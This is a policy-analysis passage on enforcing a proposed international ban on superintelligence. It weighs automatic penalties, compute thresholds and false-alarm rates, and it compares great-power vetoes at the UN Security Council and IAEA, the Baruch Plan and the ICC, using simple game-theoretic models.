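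The trade rules in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would make an automatic penalty easy to write, because they include a presumption that the agency will approve AI chip transfers between parties and refuse transfers to outsiders. A trigger could make the accused state subject to the rule for outsiders. Both drafts also require fourteen days' notice of chip transfers, so no ordinary shipment announced after the alarm could leave before the seven days ran out. A separate clause would have to hold back shipments already on their way.

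The same draft already contains two more technical reversed defaults. If the agency concludes that it cannot verify what a cluster of AI chips is doing, the owner must switch the hardware off. If it cannot track a chip factory's output, production stops until it can. In both cases uncertainty counts against the owner, and no government has to vote. A clause of this type would apply to chips already in use, whereas suspending supplies only prevents a violator from getting more.

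Somebody must still decide whether a breach happened, and counting FLOP can require judgment. Suppose inspectors know that 10,000 H100 chips ran for three days, but not how fast. If the chips averaged 50 per cent of their rated speed, they performed about 1.3 × 10^24 operations and broke the limit. At 30 per cent, they performed about 7.7 × 10^23 and stayed within it.

Whether a training run is lawful can depend as much on how the model is classified as on how much compute the run uses. Both drafts treat any further training of an existing model, meaning one that existed before the treaty, as post-training, which has a limit of 10^23 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore be lawful for a new model but a violation for an existing one. Developers often reuse parts of earlier models, so the staff would have to judge how much reuse makes a model count as an existing one.

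An automatic penalty would give that judgement unusual weight. FAS notes that the test-ban treaty's technical staff may not state any conclusion about whether a country has complied. They supply the data that governments use to reach their own conclusions. Under the sketched trigger, a certificate from the staff would be enough to start a penalty against the United States or China, so both would want a say in who signed it.

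The American attempt at snapback in 2020 shows that a deadline is of little use if governments dispute when the countdown began. The countdown could start when the training run crosses the threshold, when a rival reports it or when the staff certify it. The certification date is the easiest to prove, but using it lets a timid Director-General delay the penalty by asking for more evidence.

The test-ban treaty deals with a similar problem by starting its 96-hour period when the council receives the original request, even if the accuser later has to correct it. The accused state's time to reply runs within the same period. FAS points out that this gives an innocent state a reason to answer quickly, because the council may approve the inspection before it replies. An AI treaty could start its deadline when a party submits a report and give the staff a fixed time to certify or reject it. The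 treaty would also have to specify what happens if the staff do neither.

An order to suspend supplies works only if the suppliers obey. Cutting off China would require Taiwan to stop selling it chips, the Netherlands to stop selling it chipmaking machines and South Korea to stop selling it memory. They might well agree, especially under American pressure. Cutting off the United States would require Taiwan to stop selling chips to its main protector, which it would be very unlikely to do. The rule would formally treat the two countries equally but would threaten China far more, although China could reduce the effect by making more chips at home.

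### The cost of a false alarm

Starting penalties without a vote prevents politicians from blocking justified ones, but it also removes a chance to catch mistakes. Suppose the authority checks data centres 6,000 times a year and wrongly reports a breach in one check per thousand, which makes six false alarms a year. If real breaches occur once every two years and the authority catches them all, about 92 per cent of its alarms are false.

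A second, independent check would help a great deal. If it confirmed 95 per cent of real alarms and only 2 per cent of false ones, about 80 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. But two checks that rely on the same faulty sensor are not independent, and a real violation would continue while the second check was under way.

Whether a measure should start without a vote depends on how much damage a mistake would do. A mistaken inspection exposes some of the host's secrets and disrupts the site for a few days. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may stay on site for at most 84 hours, and the host may protect sensitive equipment unrelated to the convention. A mistaken suspension of chip supplies does more harm, but exporters can resume deliveries. Nobody can reverse a mistaken air strike. Inspections are therefore the best candidates for automatic action, followed by temporary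 suspensions. The use of force should always require a decision that somebody has to defend.

Penalties for false accusations would deter some abuse. According to the CTBTO, a state that makes a frivolous or abusive inspection request under the test-ban treaty may have to pay for the preparations, and the council can suspend that state's right to request inspections or sit on the council. Such penalties would not address honest errors by the authority's staff. Compensating suppliers and the wrongly accused state would make those errors easier to forgive, though someone would have to set the amount.

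The other safeguard is the council's power to stop the process, but if that power is too broad, it can defeat the purpose of automatic penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members cancel an inspection only for defects in the request. Similarly, an AI treaty could let the council stop a suspension only if it found the evidence mistaken. Governments could still vote for political reasons and cite technical ones, but they would have to identify an error that other countries' experts could check.

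### Emergency changes that lapse after thirty days

In both AI ban drafts, the Director-General's emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. The Director-General can change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research.

Suppose researchers find a way to train dangerous models with a tenth of the usual computation, and the Director-General cuts the main threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the lower limit stays in force only if a majority of council members present and voting accept it, so a tie ends it. In the version by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China can end it by refusing approval.

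If the council deadlocks, the old threshold returns on day 31, even though the discovery that prompted the change still exists. A developer who wanted to train at 5 × 10^23 FLOP would only have to wait until then. The run would take about 28 hours on 10,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed.

Neither draft states whether the Director-General can reissue the same change on day 31. If so, the deadline could be meaningless. Scher and colleagues also do not say whether a council member can use its veto over the technical body during the thirty days. If it can, a single founder can end the emergency power by objecting.

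Without the deadline, an unelected official could close down lawful research or force companies to switch off expensive hardware for as long as the council disagreed. Scher and colleagues defend slower review of such changes partly because overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

If the drafters are right about the danger, however, the default is the wrong one, because a threshold that is too high for a month could do far more harm than one that is too low for a year. The drafts could instead keep an emergency change that tightens a limit in force unless the council votes to cancel it, and let one that loosens a limit lapse unless the council approves it.

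In the fifteen-seat council, a majority could then undo a mistake by the Director-General. In the two-member council, cancelling a tighter limit set by the Director-General would take both votes, so one founder's support would be enough to keep it in place indefinitely. Each government would therefore have a strong reason to block any candidate for Director-General whom it expected to be strict.

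## Does a veto shield violators in practice?

The designs above differ mainly in how easily an accused great power can block a decision. This matters only if the decision would have hurt that power, and a government strong enough to demand a veto may also be strong enough to ignore a vote. Comparing the records of the Security Council and the IAEA Board gives a rough test, because both have dealt with many of the same governments, and sometimes the same events, but only the Council gives some members a veto.

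### Three vetoes

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States rejected the ruling, and Nicaragua took it to the Security Council. The United States vetoed a first resolution on 31 July, with eleven votes in favour and Britain, France and Thailand abstaining, according to Vereinte Nationen, a German journal on the UN. On 28 October it vetoed a second resolution, which called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment. That vote was also eleven to one with three abstentions, according to the UN's list of that year's meetings.

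The General Assembly issued the same call six days later by 94 votes to three, with 47 abstentions. The United States kept funding the Contras. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after an election brought in a government friendlier to the United States.

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal. Security Council Report's *S/2022/155* (2022) lists eleven members in favour, Russia against, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining. According to bne IntelliNews, the sponsors had softened the text so that China would abstain rather than veto. They also removed a reference to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force. That arguably left the resolution under Chapter VI, where the abstention rule applies. Norway told the Council that Russia should have abstained,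 but the veto stood.

The third veto, cast by Russia, protected its partner North Korea. Since 2009 a panel of eight experts had reported on who was breaking UN sanctions against North Korea, and the Council had to renew its mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia voted no, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions forbid buying North Korean weapons, and Western governments accused Russia of doing so for its war in Ukraine. In a joint statement published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN (2024), five governments called the veto an attempt to silence investigations of violations by North Korea and by Russia itself.

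The sanctions on North Korea stayed in force because they have no expiry date. Only a new resolution could lift them, and the United States would veto that. But the panel monitoring the sanctions had to be renewed by a vote each year, so a Russian veto was enough to end it.

None of the three resolutions contained a penalty. Two made demands, and the third would have kept eight experts in their jobs. This is weak evidence that vetoes rarely block penalties, because the sponsors knew who would be voting and had little reason to draft a measure that was sure to be vetoed, such as an embargo on Russia.

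### What majorities could do at the IAEA

The IAEA Board condemned Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, three times in 2022. It has also made findings against Iran and Syria, both partners of Russia.

| Date | Board decision | For | Against | Abstained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Non-compliance finding against Iran | 22 | 1 | 12 | The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 |
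| 4 February 2006 | Report on Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 |
| 9 June 2011 | Finding against Syria and report to the Council | 17 | 6 | 11 | The Council discussed the case in private and took no action |
| 3 March 2022 | Call on Russia to stop its actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites | 26 | 2 | 5 | Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant the next day |
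| 15 September 2022 | Call on Russia to leave the plant | 26 | 2 | 7 | Russia stayed |
| 17 November 2022 | Repeated call on Russia to leave | 24 | 2 | 7 | Russia stayed |
| 12 June 2025 | Non-compliance finding against Iran | 19 | 3 | 11 | Iran announced a new enrichment site, and Israel attacked Iran the next day |
| 9 September 2026 | Report on Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Russia and China rejected the decision |

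Only Russia and China voted against the IAEA Board's three resolutions on Ukraine. The Board did not find Russia in non-compliance, since as a nuclear-weapon state Russia has few inspection duties to break. But it did name Russia and tell it what to do, which the Security Council could not do because of Russia's veto.

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty held a review conference in August 2022. The conference works by consensus, so Russia was able to block the final text alone, which it did largely because of the passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. As a result, the conference adopted no formal statement about the plant.

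It did not visibly change who held the plant. IAEA experts have been stationed there since September 2022, but they got in by negotiating with both armies, and the Board's majority could not have put them there over Russian objections.

The Security Council acted after the IAEA Board reported Iran, but not after it reported Syria. In 2006 Russia and China voted with the Board's majority to report Iran, and the Council adopted four rounds of sanctions over the next four years. In 2011 they voted against reporting Syria, which inspectors believed had secretly built the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The Board reported Syria anyway, and the Council heard a briefing that July but took no further action. Questions about the site were still unresolved when the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

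The same thing seems to be happening in the newest case. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely because Russia and China oppose the report, and contrasts this with 2006.

The IAEA Board itself caused some of the delay over Iran. According to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, reporting the 2025 breach required a separate resolution, which the Board took fifteen months to adopt. The IAEA Statute tells the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, but governments have treated the timing as theirs to choose, often because they hoped to use the threat of a report in negotiations. An AI treaty could remove that choice by requiring that a finding go to every member and to the Security Council on the day the treaty's own council adopts it.

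The counting rule also mattered, because the Board ignores abstentions and seventeen votes against Syria were therefore enough. If the Statute had required a majority of all 35 members, the finding would have failed by one vote, even though only six governments openly opposed it and none had a veto.

### Vetoes that leave no record

Counting vetoes is a poor way to measure the veto's effect. *The Hidden Veto* (2004), by Céline Nahory of Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN, describes how permanent members can threaten a veto in private consultations, after which sponsors weaken a resolution or never put it to a vote. The Syrian case in 2011 fits this description, since Russia and China never had to vote on sanctions, and so does the North Korean case. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003 by 31 votes to none, but the Council adopted no resolution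 on its weapons programme until 2006, the year of its first nuclear test. China had opposed even a critical statement.

The number of vetoes a great power casts can be a misleading measure of how well it protects its friends, because sponsors may not table resolutions they expect it to veto. Suppose a sponsor values a successful resolution at ten and a vetoed one at minus five. If *p* is the chance of a veto, tabling the resolution is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below two-thirds. A great power that would veto half of all proposals against its friends will therefore face many votes and build up a long record of vetoes. If it would veto nine in ten, sponsors will table none, so it will look harmless even though it protects its friends much better.

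The count can also err in the other direction, because sponsors sometimes want a veto to embarrass the government that casts it. The sponsors of the February 2022 resolution on Ukraine can't have expected Russia to let it pass. The sponsor in the example would have tabled everything if it had gained something from failure. The number of vetoes therefore depends a good deal on how much sponsors value publicity.

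The best-documented case of blocking without a veto concerns the committee and expert panel for the UN sanctions on Iran. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise their return. Sanctions committees work by consensus, so any of the fifteen Council members can block one, including those with no veto in the Council itself.

The dispute kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for any of its committees in 2026, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*. In March the United States, as Council president, took over the chair's duties and drafted a report for the Iran committee, but the committee did not approve it. By September the committee had not met in the year since its revival, as Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported, and the Secretary-General's candidates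 for the expert panel were still awaiting approval.

Russia and China kept UN monitoring of Iran from starting for almost a year without casting a veto. They vetoed only on 17 September 2026, when the United States asked the Security Council to extend the panel's mandate. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports the vote as eleven to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Anyone relying on the list of vetoes would date the obstruction to that day, almost a year after it began.

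Procedural votes worked better. When Russia and China objected in June 2026 to holding a meeting on the subject, the Council overruled them, also by eleven votes to two with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*. This let the majority discuss the missing report over the two governments' objections, though it still couldn't get the report produced.

A permanent member may also not need its veto because a proposal lacks the nine votes required to pass. On 30 October 2026 a Russian resolution to extend the UN mission in Western Sahara won only three votes, with the United States against and eleven members abstaining. La Nación's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* points out that the United States therefore did not need its veto. A country with enough influence over elected members would often get the same result under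 majority voting. Some of what looks like a hidden veto is thus ordinary influence, which would remain if the veto were abolished.

### Would a great power obey a decision it could not block?

Defenders of the veto can accept all this and still argue that it does little harm, because it reflects power that its holders would have anyway. The political scientist John Mearsheimer made the general argument in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. Graham Allison made a similar argument about courts in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016), writing that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling when it believed the ruling infringed its sovereignty or security.

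China behaved as he predicted. In July 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China could not veto the ruling, so it declared the ruling void and kept its bases.

Russia's war is an even closer test. On 16 March 2022, about three weeks after Russia's veto, the International Court of Justice ordered Russia by thirteen votes to two to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. The order was binding and no government could veto it, but Russia kept fighting. It seems very unlikely that Russia would have withdrawn if the Security Council had made the same demand in February.

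So the veto probably did not change what Russia did with its own army, but a Council decision also binds every other state. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council voted thirteen to none to order every state to stop trading with Iraq, and Iraq's oil exports collapsed. After invading Ukraine, Russia faced sanctions only from the governments that chose to impose them. India, for example, bought about 2 per cent of its imported crude oil from Russia before that invasion and more than a third in 2023.

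The veto kept third countries free of any duty to act against Russia, which was a great help to a state that depended on oil exports. An Indian refiner that bought Russian oil in 2023 broke no UN rule. Russia is much larger than Iraq, and India might have ignored a UN embargo, as China ignored the restored sanctions on Iran, but its government would then have had to justify the purchases.

Great powers sometimes comply with decisions they can't block. In November 2003 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against American tariffs on steel. The European Union was ready to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month. Steel matters far less to a government than superintelligence would, so the case doesn't predict how the United States would respond to an order to shut down a secret AI project. But it suggests that compliance depends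 on how other states can retaliate, and the ruling made it much easier for them to retaliate together.

Governments also act as if resolutions can harm them. The United States vetoed a resolution that only asked it to obey a court, even though the veto drew more attention to its refusal to comply. If the resolution had been worthless, abstaining would have done the United States less harm.

Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) helps explain when a veto shields a violator. He modelled a Council in which one superpower can act without the Council's permission if the other veto holders refuse. The others then have a reason to compromise, since refusing may leave them with no say. NATO, for instance, bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without seeking a resolution that Russia would have vetoed. That June, Russia voted for a resolution that gave the UN a role in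 running Kosovo after the war.

On this account, a veto protects a state only as far as its rivals are unable or unwilling to act on their own. Yugoslavia was weak enough for NATO to bomb, but China is strong enough that a secret data centre there would be well protected even without a veto. Whether China would protect a smaller partner is harder to predict. If the United States could plausibly act alone against the partner's data centre, China might prefer to allow an inspection.

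### Ways round a veto

The oldest way around a veto is through the General Assembly. Under the "Uniting for Peace" procedure, which the Assembly adopted in 1950, the Council can call the Assembly into an emergency session by a procedural vote that no member can veto. The Council did this on 27 February 2022, two days after Russia's veto. It was the first time in four decades that it had done so (United Nations, 2022). On 2 March the Assembly deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal by 141 votes to five, with 35 abstentions. In April it suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24.

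The Assembly can therefore establish in under a week that most governments think a great power has broken the law. It can't impose a binding penalty, and its verdict is less useful when the facts are in dispute. Everyone could see the invasion, but if the question were whether a building in western China contained AI chips, 141 governments with no access to the evidence would have to vote based on whom they trusted.

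Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to debate each veto within ten working days. The rule makes a government explain its veto, but the debate cannot overturn it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports such a debate on 1 October 2026, ten working days after the veto on the Iran panel. The prospect of a debate may have discouraged some vetoes, but it did not stop Russia in 2024 or Russia and China in 2026. Nothing triggers a debate when a committee fails to meet for a year.

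The third workaround is for willing governments to do the work themselves. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team in October 2024 to replace the North Korea panel. Its first report, in May 2025, covered the arms trade between North Korea and Russia, presumably the subject Russia most wanted to avoid. After the September 2026 veto, according to Gulf News, one option was a similar team to monitor Iran that would include Britain, France, Germany and the United States.

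These teams can publish what their members' intelligence services know, and a veto can't close them. A report the old panel agreed on was hard to dismiss as Western propaganda, because the panel had Russian and Chinese members. But the new team includes only the United States and its allies. A bank in Singapore may take its reports seriously, but a government that wants to keep trading with North Korea has an easy excuse to ignore them.

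Coalition sanctions have a similar limit. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and others froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, a heavier penalty than most UN sanctions have imposed, but Russia could withstand the loss because it still had large customers outside the coalition.

### Inspections, findings and penalties

No majority vote in these cases got inspectors into a great power's own facilities. Iran has no veto anywhere, yet the IAEA could not return to the sites there that Israel and the United States had bombed. If China lost its veto over challenge inspections, the authority could therefore order one, but China might well openly refuse it.

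The veto does more damage to monitoring in third countries, which might well admit inspectors if no great power encouraged them to refuse. It also threatens the monitoring staff. The North Korea panel closed because its mandate ran out, and the Iran panel never started because governments could not agree on its members. Both AI ban drafts already make routine monitoring permanent, but they would be safer if the authority could appoint inspectors and publish their reports without consensus. The draft by Scher and colleagues is open to both kinds of obstruction because each founder has vetoes over the technical body.

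Removing the veto makes the clearest difference to findings about a state's conduct. In the same year, Russia blocked any verdict on its conduct in the Security Council and at the treaty review conference but failed to block one at the IAEA Board, where it had no veto. Bodies that vote by majority can condemn a great power and have done so repeatedly.

A finding against Russia did not change its policy, and one against Iran may have made it less cooperative. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) describes Iran's announcement as an immediate response to the June vote. Israel attacked the next day. It had almost certainly planned the attack already, so the finding is unlikely to have caused the war, but the timing shows a risk for an AI ban authority. If the council can declare a breach but has no peaceful penalty ready, governments that already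 favour force can cite the finding to justify it.

A veto is most effective at shielding middle-sized partners of great powers from penalties. Binding UN sanctions hurt Iran when Russia and China allowed them, but Syria never faced any over its reactor. If China could veto an AI ban authority's penalties, a country China protects might host forbidden training runs with little risk of a global embargo.

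When the violator is itself a great power, its veto on penalties gives it limited protection, because the realistic threat is a coalition of countries acting on their own. How well a coalition works depends on which trade it cuts off. Russia found new buyers for its oil under sanctions because many countries want oil and can refine it. Only a few countries supply the most advanced AI chips, and most of them are American allies. They could cut off China without asking the Security Council, and a majority finding that China had broken the ban would help them justify the cost to their own companies.

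## Would the great powers refuse to join without a veto?

An authority can outvote China or the United States only if they have joined it, and supporters of a great-power veto predict that neither would join a body that could outvote them. As a precedent, these supporters can cite the Soviet Union's rejection of a 1946 US proposal for an international atomic energy authority whose penalties no state could veto.

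### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs, and it would inspect everything else. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. Baruch also wanted the treaty to set punishments in advance and told the Commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

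Baruch added that demand himself. The technical parts of his plan came from an earlier American report overseen by Dean Acheson of the State Department. That report relied on warning time, since a government that seized the atomic plants on its territory would still need many months to build bombs, and other countries could respond. Acheson thought the clause on punishment added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty said. He also thought the clause would probably drive the Soviet Union away. Stettinius had defended the Security Council veto with much the same reasoning a year earlier.

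Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. His draft convention would have required states to destroy all atomic weapons within three months, according to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Only the United States had any to destroy. In July he rejected the American plan outright, and in October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned it as a way of keeping the American monopoly.

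Cables published with the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Moscow then made some concessions on inspections. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned on 12 October that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. In early December Molotov told the other governments that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work, though he still wanted it to apply to punishment.

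Some of America's allies would have accepted less than Baruch wanted. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had complained about American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported his demand for an immediate showdown. He agreed to send the report back for redrafting, but the ban on vetoes remained. On 30 December the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko objected that removing the veto violated the UN Charter, according to a New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never adopted the plan.

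The plan would probably have failed even if Baruch had left the veto alone, because any one of three other disputes might have been enough to defeat it. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, according to the Wilson Center, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and said Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. The Americans also wanted working controls before they disarmed, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Finally, an authority that owned mines and factories would have put foreign managers inside a closed Soviet economy.

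Still, the Soviet government had good reason to fear majority votes. It had just lost one by ten to none, in a body where only Poland sided with it. A record held by the National Library of New Zealand summarises the later Soviet complaint that the agency would be a trust "dominated by the United States through the voting majority". The United States was offering to give up a veto over punishment when it could expect to win nearly every vote.

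An AI ban would avoid part of the 1946 dispute. Nobody has built superintelligence, so nobody would have to surrender it first. But the United States and China both have projects that could lead to it, and either could negotiate to slow the other down while continuing its own work, as Stalin did.

### Bodies that great powers joined or refused

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Under a 1994 draft of its statute, the court would have needed the Security Council's agreement to prosecute anyone over a situation that the Council was handling under Chapter VII, so any permanent member could have blocked the case. Under the final statute of 1998, a case can proceed unless the Council passes a resolution to suspend it, which it can do for twelve months at a time. A permanent member can veto that resolution, but no single member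 can stop a case alone.

The United States and China voted against the statute. Russia signed it in 2000 but never ratified it, and withdrew its signature in November 2016, two days after the court's prosecutor described the situation in Crimea as an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Britain and France, the other two permanent members of the Security Council, joined even though they too were giving up the protection that the 1994 draft offered.

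The United States also objected to the court's jurisdiction over citizens of countries that have not joined. The court can try them if the alleged crime took place on a member's territory, and the United States has more troops abroad than any other country. Neither the United States nor Russia is a member, but in 2020 the court authorised an investigation that covered American conduct in Afghanistan, and in 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin. The United States responded to the Afghan investigation by sanctioning court officials, which gives some indication of how a great power might treat an AI ban authority that claimed powers over non-members.

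All five permanent members belong to the OPCW, where none has a veto. By the 1990s chemical weapons were of little use to countries with nuclear weapons and modern air forces, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, so each had a lot to gain from the destruction of the other's stock. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, which is partly why the American chemical industry lobbied for ratification.

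However, a 1998 US law allows the president to refuse an inspection of any American site on national security grounds. Refusing would break the convention, but the law gives the United States something close to a veto over inspections on its own soil. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a president would block one. The great powers' membership of the OPCW is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they would let a majority send inspectors into their military sites. The OPCW also leaves binding sanctions to the Security Council, so Russia, China and the United States kept their vetoes over the heaviest penalties when they joined.

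A few more cases help to separate the effect of the voting rule from other reasons for joining or staying out.

| Treaty or body | Could one permanent member block penalties against itself? | Permanent members that joined |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority, proposed 1946 | No | The Soviet Union refused, and nobody created it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes, because complaints go to the Security Council | All five |
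| World Trade Organization, 1995 | No, though it can obstruct appeals by blocking judges | All five |
| OPCW, 1997 | Yes, for binding UN sanctions, but not for findings | All five |
| ICC, 1998 statute | No | Britain and France |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | The treaty has no council that could punish anyone | None |

The nuclear weapons ban is the clearest sign that great powers refuse treaties for reasons unrelated to voting rules. It has no executive council that could outvote them, yet none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, because they want to keep their weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention kept the veto, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council joined. But the Soviet Union built a huge secret weapons programme after joining, which suggests that a veto may help to recruit a government that does not intend to comply.

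The World Trade Organization is the best evidence that great powers would join without a veto. China joined in 2001 and Russia in 2012, when the rules already let a government that won a dispute retaliate without the loser's consent. They risked higher tariffs on some of their exports in return for better access to every other member's market.

Great powers seem to accept majority decisions most readily when the forbidden activity is worth little to them and their rivals give up as much as they do. The ICC offered the United States hardly any reciprocity, since joining would not have made Russian or Chinese soldiers behave better. A ban on superintelligence would offer a great deal, because the United States and China would each be restraining the competitor it fears most. But the forbidden activity would be far more valuable to them than nerve gas, and they would be the countries most likely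 to be accused of violations. In both respects, the ban looks more like the Baruch Plan than the OPCW.

### A model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers can show how these considerations combine. Suppose that restraining its rival is worth 10 to a great power. The authority succeeds with probability 0.8 if neither great power has a veto, but only 0.4 if both do, because a shared veto also protects the rival. Wrongful enforcement, meaning a penalty for a breach that the state did not commit, is worth −12. It happens with probability *p* without vetoes and never happens with them. Staying out is worth zero.

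Joining is then worth 8 − 12*p* without vetoes (0.8 × 10 − 12*p*) and 4 with them (0.4 × 10). The state prefers vetoes when *p* is above one third, because 8 − 12*p* is then less than 4. It refuses to join a body without vetoes when *p* is above two thirds, because joining is then worth less than zero.

| Chance of wrongful enforcement, *p* | Value of joining without vetoes | Value of joining with vetoes | What the state does |
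|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 4 | Prefers a body without vetoes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Prefers vetoes, but would join without them |
| 0.8 | −1.6 | 4 | Joins only if it has a veto |

A government in the middle row would gain by pretending to be in the bottom row. If it insists it will never join without a veto and the others believe it, it gets 4 instead of 2. Threats to stay out are therefore poor evidence of what a government would do if the others refused to give it a veto.

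The chance of a false accusation, *p*, covers the whole life of the treaty, so even a small yearly risk can bring it to one third. A yearly risk of 2 per cent adds up to about 33 per cent over twenty years, the minimum period that ControlAI's plan calls for, and a yearly risk of a little over 5 per cent adds up to two thirds. A government would need to trust the council a great deal to believe that the risk would stay lower than that for several decades, under leaders nobody can predict.

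Now suppose one country can have a veto without the other. A veto for the rival cuts the chance of restraining it from 0.8 to 0.4, while the state's own veto only protects it from wrongful enforcement.

| | Rival has no veto | Rival has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| State has no veto | 8 − 12*p* | 4 − 12*p* |
| State has a veto | 8 | 4 |

Each country does better with its own veto, whether or not the other has one. If both therefore choose a veto, each gets 4. But if *p* is below one third for both, each would have been better off if neither had a veto. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each make the choice that is best for them individually and end up with a result that both like less than another available one. A treaty can solve this by removing both vetoes at once. But the American and Chinese negotiators would have to consider what a veto does for the other side, and the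 protection it gives their own country will be much easier to explain in public debate at home.

The two governments may also rate the danger differently. If the United States puts *p* at 0.2 and China puts it at 0.5, a body without vetoes is worth 5.6 to the United States and 2 to China, so both would join, though China would object. If China's estimate rises to 0.7, the value to China falls to −0.4, and the United States has to choose between a body with vetoes and no body. The second case resembles 1946, when the Americans had little to fear from majority votes and the Soviets had a lot.

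A treaty could also remove the veto for inspections and keep it for penalties, as Molotov suggested. Suppose that this restrains the rival with probability 0.6, and that a wrongful inspection, with its loss of secrets, does harm of only 2. A government with a *p* of 0.5 would then value joining at 6 − 1, or 5, which is more than it gets with a full veto or with none. The result depends on the invented numbers, but splitting the veto will tend to be the better choice whenever inspections provide much of the restraint, since a mistaken inspection does comparatively little harm.

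The model leaves out governments that intend to cheat. They would want a veto to block enforcement against themselves, but would say they feared false accusations, just as an honest government would. The model also assumes that a veto removes the risk of wrongful enforcement, but a rival that believes a false intelligence report can still impose sanctions or attack without the council's approval.

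### Where governments stood in late 2026

None of the major governments has endorsed a ban on superintelligence, so their statements are about much weaker forms of international control.

The United States has been the most hostile to international control of AI. Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", as Anews reported. He wanted each country to regulate AI through its own legislature, and he saw no reason to pause development. The Trump administration had already opposed a body with far less power than a ban authority would have. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a forty-member scientific panel on AI, which can study risks but cannot issue orders. The vote was 117 to two, according to the United Nations record, with only Paraguay joining the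 United States in opposition. The Assembly had agreed to create the panel by consensus the previous August.

Lauren Lovelace of the US mission also argued in February that the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. She was objecting to who would control such a body as well as to its existence.

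China's public position is nearly the opposite. At the September meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global governance system to be set up as soon as possible, according to the Russian outlet CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", which dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* interpreted as aimed at the United States. "Consensus" may simply mean wide support for the rules, but as a voting rule it would give China a veto.

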